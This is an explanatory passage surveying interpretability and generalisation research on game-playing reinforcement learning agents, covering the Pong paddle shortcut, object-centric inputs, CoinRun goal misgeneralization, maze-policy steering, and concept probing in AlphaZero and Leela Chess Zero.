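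On nine Atari games, the SCoBots did about as well as ordinary deep agents trained for the same 20 million frames. In Pong, the tree chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The researchers discovered the problem from this tree, more than ten years after DQN had learned to play the game, and then confirmed it in the ordinary deep agents by hiding the opponent.

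To fix this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. It scored 17.5 on the ordinary game, against 17.2 for SCoBots trained without any human guidance, so the information about the opponent had added little. These agents won by hitting steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching, so they had little need to know where it was in order to aim away from it.

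Removing the whole object mattered because a neural agent could have rebuilt the shortcut if the researchers had deleted only "distance between the paddles" from its inputs and kept the opponent's position. They also tried leaving out the relation functions, so that agents received only the properties of individual objects. This hurt the decision trees in six of the nine games but the neural networks in only one, because a network can work out a distance from two positions by itself.

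Changing the reward also worked. When the researchers gave an agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, it learned to play without relying on the opponent. The agent could still see the opponent, but the extra reward made the ball more useful to learn from early on.

Both repairs depended on somebody knowing what was wrong. Bottlenecks make that more likely, but they also require a list of concepts adequate for the game. In Pacman-style games an agent has to find its way through a maze, and the SCoBots' objects and distances do not describe the maze. Delfosse and colleagues also read their objects from the game's memory, almost without error. When they simulated a worse extractor that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, neural versions of the agents still learned about as well on every game except Kangaroo.

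### Pixels, masks and lists

Giving an agent objects instead of pixels might keep it from learning bad visual habits. Blüml and colleagues compared six forms of input, ranging from grey pixels to a list of objects. The four in between are still images. The first shows the objects as they appear but blacks out the background. The second replaces each object with a white box, and the third colours the box by object type. The fourth puts each type of object in a separate image, or plane, so the network receives, for example, one image showing only the ball and another showing only the opponent.

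They trained a PPO agent with each input on the normal games and then tested it, with no further training, on HackAtari's versions. In Pong every agent learned to win by the maximum of 21 points. Their average scores on the changed games were very different:

| Input | Opponent stops moving | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Grey pixels | −4.38 | not reported |
| Objects cut out of the background | 20.00 | 21.00 |
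| White boxes | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| Boxes coloured by type | 8.25 | 21.00 |
| One plane per type | 12.44 | 21.00 |
| List of objects and properties | −21.00 | −20.88 |

The agent given the list, which names the objects most explicitly, did worst, losing every point against an opponent that had become easier to beat. The best result came from the agent given the cut-out objects, which are not named.

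Blüml and colleagues attribute the success of the images to a preference for nearby things. Image filters combine information from neighbouring parts of the screen, and the ball touches the agent's paddle, so a network with such filters should readily learn to use the ball. That could explain why the list failed, since it has no layout. It doesn't explain why the pixel agent failed, because that agent used the same kind of filters. Pong's background is also nearly blank, so cutting out the objects changes the picture very little, yet the agent given the cut-out objects scored 20 and the pixel agent scored −4.38. Each result comes from only three training runs of ten games each, and the uncertainty range for the agent with one plane per type ran from −1 to 20. Differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

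In the table, the three agents that saw boxes or planes played perfectly when the opponent was hidden, but much worse when it was visible and stood still. A stationary opponent gives false information about where the ball is going. These agents could evidently return the ball without seeing the opponent, but their lower scores suggest that its position still influenced them when it was visible.

Object-based inputs have a more dependable advantage when only the appearance of a game changes. A list of positions is the same whatever colour the objects are, so an agent that receives it cannot have learned to depend on colour. When the fighters in Boxing were recoloured, the pixel agent's score fell from 96.31 to −2.38, while the agent with the list scored 100 before and after the change. White boxes and planes also remove colour, and Blüml and colleagues found that they were robust to visual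 changes across several games. The protection was much weaker when the rules or the behaviour of objects changed, such as when the cars in Freeway moved differently.

Leaving things out can also remove information the agent needs. In Riverraid, the player flies a plane along a winding river, and the masks removed the river's banks. In the original game, the agent with cut-out objects and the pixel agent scored about the same (7,939 and 7,849), because an agent can learn the course of the river by playing the same game many times. When the researchers straightened the river, the pixel agent still scored 6,689, but the agent with cut-out objects dropped to 2,904 because it couldn't see that the river had changed.

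One way around this is to keep the pixels and add information about objects. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) described a design in which a program that detects k types of object adds k channels to the image's three colour channels. *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach systematically on modified Atari games. Object channels substantially improved performance under changes that the agents had not met in training, with little loss of performance on the original games. Agents given both object channels and raw pixels were also more robust than agents given pixels alone, and learned from less experience. However, a network that receives both kinds of input can still learn to depend on either.

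### Where objects are, and which ones matter

How an input describes an object's position turns out to matter a good deal. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most object-based agents receive absolute coordinates, measured from a corner of the screen. In Asterix, where the player collects objects such as cauldrons, a cauldron just to the right of the player then looks like a different situation on every platform, and the agent has to learn the same response again for each. The researchers instead subtracted the player's position from everything else:

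relative position = object's position − player's position

The researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on modified HackAtari versions of ten. They used a simple network, which takes all the coordinates as one long list, and a transformer, which handles objects as a set. With absolute coordinates, the simple network lost 62% of its performance on the modified games and the transformer lost 30%. With relative coordinates, they lost 7% and 4%. The agent that learned from pixels lost 7%, so the agents given object coordinates were considerably less robust than the pixel agent until the researchers made those coordinates relative. These figures average only the middle half of the results, which keeps extreme scores from dominating but could hide a collapse in one or two games.

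The effect was clearest when the researchers shifted the whole picture without changing anything in it. The pixel agent lost 88%, and the two agents with absolute coordinates lost about half. Such a shift doesn't change relative coordinates, so the agents that used them were almost unaffected.

Liang and colleagues' hand-written offsets also described things relative to each other. In both cases, people put their knowledge of the games into the input, and the choice of reference point is part of that knowledge. In a simple chasing game called Tag, a transformer caught its target 22.4 times per attempt when positions were measured from the player, but 0.7 times when they were measured from an irrelevant moving object.

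Relative coordinates wouldn't remove the shortcut in Pong, however. The SCoBots' decision tree relied on the vertical distance between the paddles, which is already relative to the player. The ball's vertical distance from the player is nearly the same, because the opponent and the ball are at nearly the same height. The agent can use names and coordinates to distinguish the two objects, but in the training games it earns almost the same reward whichever one it follows.

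Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* and ran into the problem themselves. They wrote a program that watches a game along with the console's memory and looks for equations that describe how each object moves. For Pong, it correctly found where the memory stores the ball's vertical speed. But even with a complete list of the game's objects, it used the same number as the opponent's speed, because the two usually match and that equation is simpler than the real rule, in which the opponent moves up or down depending on where the ball is. The researchers propose letting the program change the ball's speed and check whether the opponent's movement changes as the equation predicts.

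## CoinRun: the coin or the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game that researchers built to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. The agent starts at the left of the level, runs and jumps past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava, and collects a coin at the far right. A program generates each level's layout, so an agent trained on many levels can't succeed by memorising a route. The coin is the only reward, but it is always next to a wall at the end of the level, so an agent that heads for the end earns as much in training as one that heads for the coin. Two groups of researchers studied agents trained on this game, one by looking inside the network and the other by moving the coin.

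### Finding features for coins and buzzsaws

In 2020, interpretability researchers, who study the internals of neural networks, trained an agent on CoinRun with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The trained agent failed only about one level in 200. Its network had no memory and received a single 64 × 64 pixel image at each step, so the game displayed the agent's speed in one corner. Since the coin is the only reward, the network's value estimate is close to the probability that the agent will finish the level.

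The researchers wanted to know which activations in a hidden layer raised or lowered this estimate. They used integrated gradients, an attribution method, meaning one that divides an output into contributions from different parts of the network. Let a be the layer's activations and F(a) the value that the later layers compute from them. The method scales the activations up from zero to their actual size and adds up the effect of each one along the way:

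attribution = a · ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here ∇F(αa) is the rate at which the value changes with each activation when all of them are scaled to a fraction α of their actual size, and the multiplication is elementwise. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the estimate and what the network would output if the layer were all zeros. For the two-input estimate with the lamp and the exit, the attributions would be 0.9 for the lamp and 0.1 for the exit.

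The layer they studied has 32 channels, each with a number for every position in the picture, which is too much to read directly. The researchers therefore calculated attributions for a few thousand screens and put them in a table X, with a row for each position on each screen and a column for each channel. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

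X ≈ WH

Each row of H is a direction, which is a weighted mixture of channels. W records how much of each direction is present at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Most of the directions were close to single channels.

The researchers labelled each direction by looking at the patches of screen where it was most active. When they used four directions, the labels were buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and agents or enemies moving right. Coins usually raised the value estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it. Some of the network's mistakes fitted these labels. In one, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall and looked like a coin.

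Attributions sometimes had the wrong sign, and the researchers suggested that correlations in the levels caused this. Every level ends with a coin and a long wall. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way, the estimate is correct on every training level.

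### Removing the buzzsaw feature

The researchers tested their labels by editing the network's weights. For a feature with direction v, they built the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

and multiplied it into the weights of the next layer. This removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what had caused the failures:

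| Network | Failures from buzzsaws | From enemies moving left | From enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly affected its intended object. The smaller rise in the last column may be because enemies can change direction. These results are good evidence that the agent used these features to avoid obstacles. The attributions alone could not have shown this, since they concerned only the value estimate.

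The last row of the table shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by about 32 percentage points, while removing the feature raised them by about 12 points, or 39% as much, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. When the researchers repeated the editing procedure, they reached only about 50% blindness on this measure before the agent's other abilities suffered.

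### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers found their clearest features in the third of the network's five layers of image filters, where the features corresponded to objects. Earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised arrangements of colours, and later ones contained mixtures that were hard to decipher. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects but draws them from a small set of images, and its rules never change. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which states that a network tends to develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction if, and only if, its training situations vary enough at that level. They reasoned that general features are of little use where a network can memorise instead.

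To test this, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each number. Two researchers separately scored eight features of each network for whether they responded to the same objects consistently and whether their effect on the value estimate made sense. The averages below are over both networks, and for the scores also over both researchers:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features scored as interpretable | Range of scores |
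|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels. For the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level and the features responded to irrelevant background objects, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps were left.

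The trend is large, but the researchers called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The scoring was subjective, and for one of the 100-level networks the two scores were 52.5% and 8.75%. The scorers weren't told how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from how smooth the value estimates were. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. Features lost marks for responding to the background, as a network that memorises levels would be expected to do, so the scores themselves partly measured generalisation.

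*Facts in Stats* (2025) provides some related evidence from language models. The experiment froze a model's features and retrained only the final layer. With features learned from diverse text, the model performed perfectly even when the final layer was retrained on text with little diversity. Training the whole model further on that text then made its performance worse. This supports a link between diversity and useful features, but the experiment did not test whether people could interpret the features.

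### Moving the coin

CoinRun always puts the coin at the end of the level, no matter how many levels it generates. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels and then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end.

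Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, a name Rohin Shah proposed. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one it was trained on. In a capability failure, the agent would also earn little reward, but because it got stuck or fell into the lava, for example, and it wouldn't appear to be pursuing any goal.

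To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. The first is that it is acting to maximise some reward function R. The second is that it is a "device", which responds to each observation by a fixed rule, d, with no goal. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the possible rewards or rules:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

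where η is the weight given to each possibility in advance. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. The researchers tried this on paths that they generated on a 20 × 20 grid. When a path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of 99.99% that it came from a goal-directed agent. When a path wandered at random until it happened to meet a memorised route, the probability was 7%.

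The calculation is impractical in a game as large as CoinRun, where the researchers relied on watching what the agents did. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward.

This matters in CoinRun because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a 2023 paper titled *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding enemies and lava. In one level, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there while the coin was visible behind it.

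Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents hit the coin slightly more often than this, so the coin may have attracted them a little.

Two of the paper's five authors, including Armstrong, worked at a company called Aligned AI, and the paper's purpose was to show what a proprietary method could do. The program used unrewarded screens from 50 levels with moved coins to produce two guesses about what the reward was for, reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person picked the coin, and after further training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A single choice between two goals supplied the information missing from the original training, although the program first had to find those goals.

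### Two proxies in one network

Langosco and colleagues also tested the actor, which chooses the agent's actions, separately from the critic, which estimates value. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall at the end. The agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times that it got there. If the actor had learned to go where the critic's estimate was highest, the agent should have stopped just before the wall. The actor had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned to give a high value to being next to the wall. In ordinary levels the agent can't go past the wall, so this difference never showed during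 training.

This critic's indifference to the coin seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which the coin raised the value estimate, but the two groups had trained different networks. Langosco's team tested the first group's published network to see whether it would also run past a moved coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021, a forum post) reported that this network behaved just like the team's own, ignoring the coin unless it ran into the coin by accident.

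So a network can detect the coin, and the coin can raise its value estimate, while its behaviour is aimed at something else. The value estimate predicts reward, and in the training levels a visible coin was a good sign that the reward was close, whatever the agent was heading for. The actor only had to choose actions that led to reward, and moving right past the obstacles was enough.

This evidence has a gap, because the first group measured the coin's effect on the value estimate in ordinary levels, while the later test of behaviour used levels with moved coins. When jbkjr and Langosco calculated attributions in moved-coin levels, the coin generally no longer had a positive effect. A commenter on the post gave two reasons to be careful with that result. The moved-coin levels came from a later version of CoinRun without the painted speed markers, so the coin's position was not their only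 difference from the training levels. The researchers had also used the moved-coin levels to select which directions to examine, so they may have missed a coin feature with a weaker influence. The commenter suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their effect on the modified ones, but had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

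### How many levels need a moved coin

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents became much better at going for it. More randomisation helped further. The 2% figure is not a general threshold for fixing the problem.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal differed from a proxy. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of training levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a second game, where the agent collects keys to open chests and tends to collect more keys than it can use. In the third game, where the cheese is usually on a dish, 1%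 was enough.

Rare exceptions have little effect because training maximises the average return. If an agent can earn at most 1 in a level, and it gets nothing in the 1% of levels where the cheese has moved, its average falls by at most 0.01. An optimiser that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce an agent that goes to the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead trained agents to minimise their largest regret, where

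regret = best possible return in a level − the agent's return in that level

A second program keeps finding levels with high regret and gives them to the agent for more practice. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese has moved, so it gets more of those levels. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods taught the agent to find the cheese even though it had moved in only 1% of the original levels. The methods work less well when the program can't determine the best possible return. In the game with keys and chests, one version that estimated it from the best return seen so far did worse than ordinary training. If no level in the original set separates the two goals, the program has to be able to create one.

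### Colour or shape

The proxy can also be a colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way). Following colour or shape would have earned the same reward in training, and they attribute the agent's preference for colour to the biases of the network and the training method.

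Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco's agent showed. They trained 108 agents, some to reach one object, such as a red cross or a black ring, and others to reach two in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Brown and Young attribute the result to the known biases of networks with image filters, but Langosco's agent also had such a network and learned with PPO, as theirs did. The two experiments used different objects and colours, and Langosco's agent trained for far longer. Nobody has yet isolated which difference matters, so it isn't safe to assume that agents generally favour colour over shape.

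Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. In their model, each feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training on an object changes those weights until the object's value reaches a target. In a simplified version with a target of 1, all weights start at zero and change at the same rate. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" 0.5 each. A black cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 each to "black" and "cross". The final weights are 0.5 for red, 0.75 for cross and 0.25 for black, which would have reached 0.5 if training had used only the black cross.

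The full model lets features be learned at different speeds and affect each other. It was fitted only to agents trained in one stage, but it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to have had a fairly small effect overall. Each agent was trained with only one random seed.

### Redirecting a mouse

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the networks that Langosco's team had trained. It was trained to guide a mouse to cheese that was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares of a maze. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top right corner, so a single label such as "goes to the corner" doesn't describe the network well. In about 5,000 mazes where the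 routes to the cheese and the corner forked, the mouse reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted with 82% accuracy whether it would. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance from the fork was short, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers inspected these grids and found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location. They replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

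The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value at a chosen location. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, but moving the real cheese worked better than either. As with the buzzsaws, the network had other ways of tracking the object that the researchers hadn't found.

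Steering also had uneven effects. Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top right corner attracted the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

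A later study suggests that dedicated channels of this kind may not be typical. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that has to collect blue, green and red keys in that order before it reaches a gem. In the later layers of its network, the same channels responded to all four objects, and the level of activation varied with the object. When the researchers put all four objects in a maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. After they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time and could still find its way.

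The activations were strongly negative around objects the agent hadn't collected yet, and moved towards zero as it collected them. The uniform increase may therefore have made the game look further along than it was. Sparse autoencoders trained on two of the layers also didn't separate the objects into different features. Most of these results come from one saved version of a single small network, but they show that a search for one channel per object could miss how a network represents its current target.

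## Chess and Go: human concepts, new concepts and one the network misjudges

Chess players have spent centuries naming what matters in a position, so researchers who study a chess network have many more concepts to look for than coins and buzzsaws. They can test whether a network that never saw a human game learned the same concepts, and whether it learned any that people lack. The Go program KataGo, which learned in much the same way, plays at a superhuman level but misjudges one kind of position that a human player would handle correctly.

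### Learning chess without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its network takes in a board position and outputs a probability p(m) for each move m and a value v, the expected result of the game. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations, visiting moves with a high p(m) more often and using v to judge the positions it reaches. Moves that lead to good positions also get more visits, and the program usually plays the most visited move.

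Visit counts tend to be a better guide than the network's first guess, because they take later moves into account. Training therefore pushes the network's probabilities towards them by minimising

−Σ π(m) · log p(m)

where π(m) is the share of visits that went to move m. If a move received 600 of 800 visits, the target for its probability is 0.75. Another term trains v to predict the result of the game. The improved network then guides the search better, which produces better games to learn from. Engineers provide the rules and a way of encoding the board, but no openings, piece values or human games.

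### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained probes on the activations of AlphaZero's network to find out whether it had learned concepts that people use. They defined a concept as any function that gives each position a number. Many of these concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for features such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

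The main part of the network has 20 blocks of layers, each ending in 16,384 activations. For every concept, every block and many saved versions of the network, the team fitted a linear probe

ĉ = w · z + b

where z is the list of activations and ĉ is the predicted value of the concept. Fitting penalised the total size of the weights in w, so each probe could rely on only a small share of the activations. The positions came from human games, with up to 100,000 for training and others held back for testing. For concepts with a continuous value, the score was

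r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value and c̄ its average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. As controls, the team also fitted probes to the raw board encoding and to random numbers in place of a concept. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the raw board, so the network's own computation had made them more accessible.

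Some of the concepts that probes predicted well were complex. Once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps, probes from the tenth block onwards predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position, which combines all its formulas, with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and were more accurate in later blocks. The input shows only the current position and a few earlier ones, so the network must compute something about the opponent's possible next moves.

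Concepts involving pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, accounted for a disproportionate share of the failures. The method may partly explain this, because a probe that can use only a few activations will miss information spread over many squares, and there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

Linear probes predicted threats and the balance of material (which pieces each side has) best from early blocks and much worse from later ones. The later blocks had either used that information and dropped it or encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Maps of a network's last hidden layer, like the early maps of Atari-playing networks, could miss such features.

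Many concepts became easier to predict at around 32,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's value estimate. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000. Before seeing these numbers, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games between successive versions. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

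A second training run developed the concepts in much the same way, but separate runs did not always settle on the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave about 90% probability to a knight move known as the Berlin defence. The other two gave it less than 10% and preferred a pawn move. Chess theory rates the two replies about equally, so the reward did not determine this choice, as with the colour of the line in the maze.

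### What a good regression leaves open

McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation. A probe that predicts king safety may be detecting another quantity that correlates with king safety in human games. Testing on new positions from the same source can't rule this out, because the two quantities will be correlated there too.

The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score show that "Stockfish score" is only an approximate label for what the probe finds in AlphaZero's network. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formulas can ignore imminent captures because its search plays out the exchange before the formulas are applied. AlphaZero's network sometimes has to evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange, so it needs a score close to Stockfish's that also accounts for imminent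 captures.

It is hard to change one concept in a chess position without changing others. Suppose a queen stands between its own king and an attacking piece that can capture it. Moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so an experimenter who makes that move changes both concepts at once. Editing the network's activations instead of the position avoids this problem but may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

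### Concepts that human players lacked

Engineers can write a chess program's features to include king safety, but not a concept that no player has thought of. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They could not start from labels, so they started from AlphaZero's choices. They took positions in which two late versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each, the search had produced a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. If AlphaZero preferred a line because of some concept, that concept should be more present along it than along the others. Writing z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ for the activations t moves into the preferred line and an inferior one, the team looked for the vector v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that

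v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Keeping ‖v‖₁ small favours vectors that use few activations. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers filtered these vectors in two ways. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that best exemplified the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if this training improved the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

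The other filter was for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each batch of activations. They then measured how well each set could rebuild a concept vector:

novelty = error using human-game directions − error using AlphaZero-game directions

They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. The human games went through AlphaZero's network, so a high score means only that positions from human games make less use of a direction in that network. It doesn't prove that no human player has ever had the idea.

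Four leading grandmasters took part in the teaching study: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main lines of calculation, and afterwards tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

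| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. The first three players were given 12 per round and the fourth 16, and the fourth improved by only one puzzle. Together, their correct answers rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. The final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. The student network's test included a comparison using random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmasters' test did not. Some of their improvement could therefore come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general.

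In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a knight, provokes a pawn move, and then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it straight away. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness like this, but the reason for doing it here, to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later, was less familiar. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles for this concept and two of four after studying it. Another concept involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found the right move in one of its puzzles before studying the concept but missed one afterwards.

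Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies ideas and how it combines them, for instance by giving less weight to material. This is a more modest finding than a set of wholly unknown concepts, but it still makes hand-written features inadequate, because an engineer with a complete list of human chess concepts would have lacked these combinations. The study doesn't show how much AlphaZero relies on them. When the researchers amplified vectors for strategic themes that humans had already labelled, the network solved more puzzles on those themes, but they did not run this test on the newly discovered concepts.

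### Looking ahead inside a single pass

AlphaZero explicitly searches through future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network can also look ahead internally, with the search switched off. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Their version was a transformer with 15 layers and a separate list of activations for each of the board's 64 squares. It learned by imitating the search results of an earlier Leela network.

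They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They removed the puzzles that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela failed to solve, which left about 22,500. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

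To test this, the researchers searched for a small change to each puzzle's board, such as an added pawn, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched in the changed board's activations one square at a time and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives it. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, patching the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

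A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, and that weight controls how much information one square takes in from the other. In one head in layer 12, a single weight connects the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Other heads connected squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the researchers used these heads to block information about what the third move would achieve, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

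A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Together, the probe and the interventions are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it. This evidence comes from difficult puzzles that Leela solves, many of which involve sacrifices, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues did not work out the full algorithm or test whether Leela compares different lines.

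*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether Leela considers alternative lines, using 609 puzzles that each had two about equally good ones. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as expected if the network weighs both. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weak signs of effects from the seventh. But the mechanism depended heavily on the pattern of squares. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate. Cruz concluded that the experiments could not settle whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Leela had search results to imitate, but an agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban developed internal plans without them.

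### Solved, then overruled

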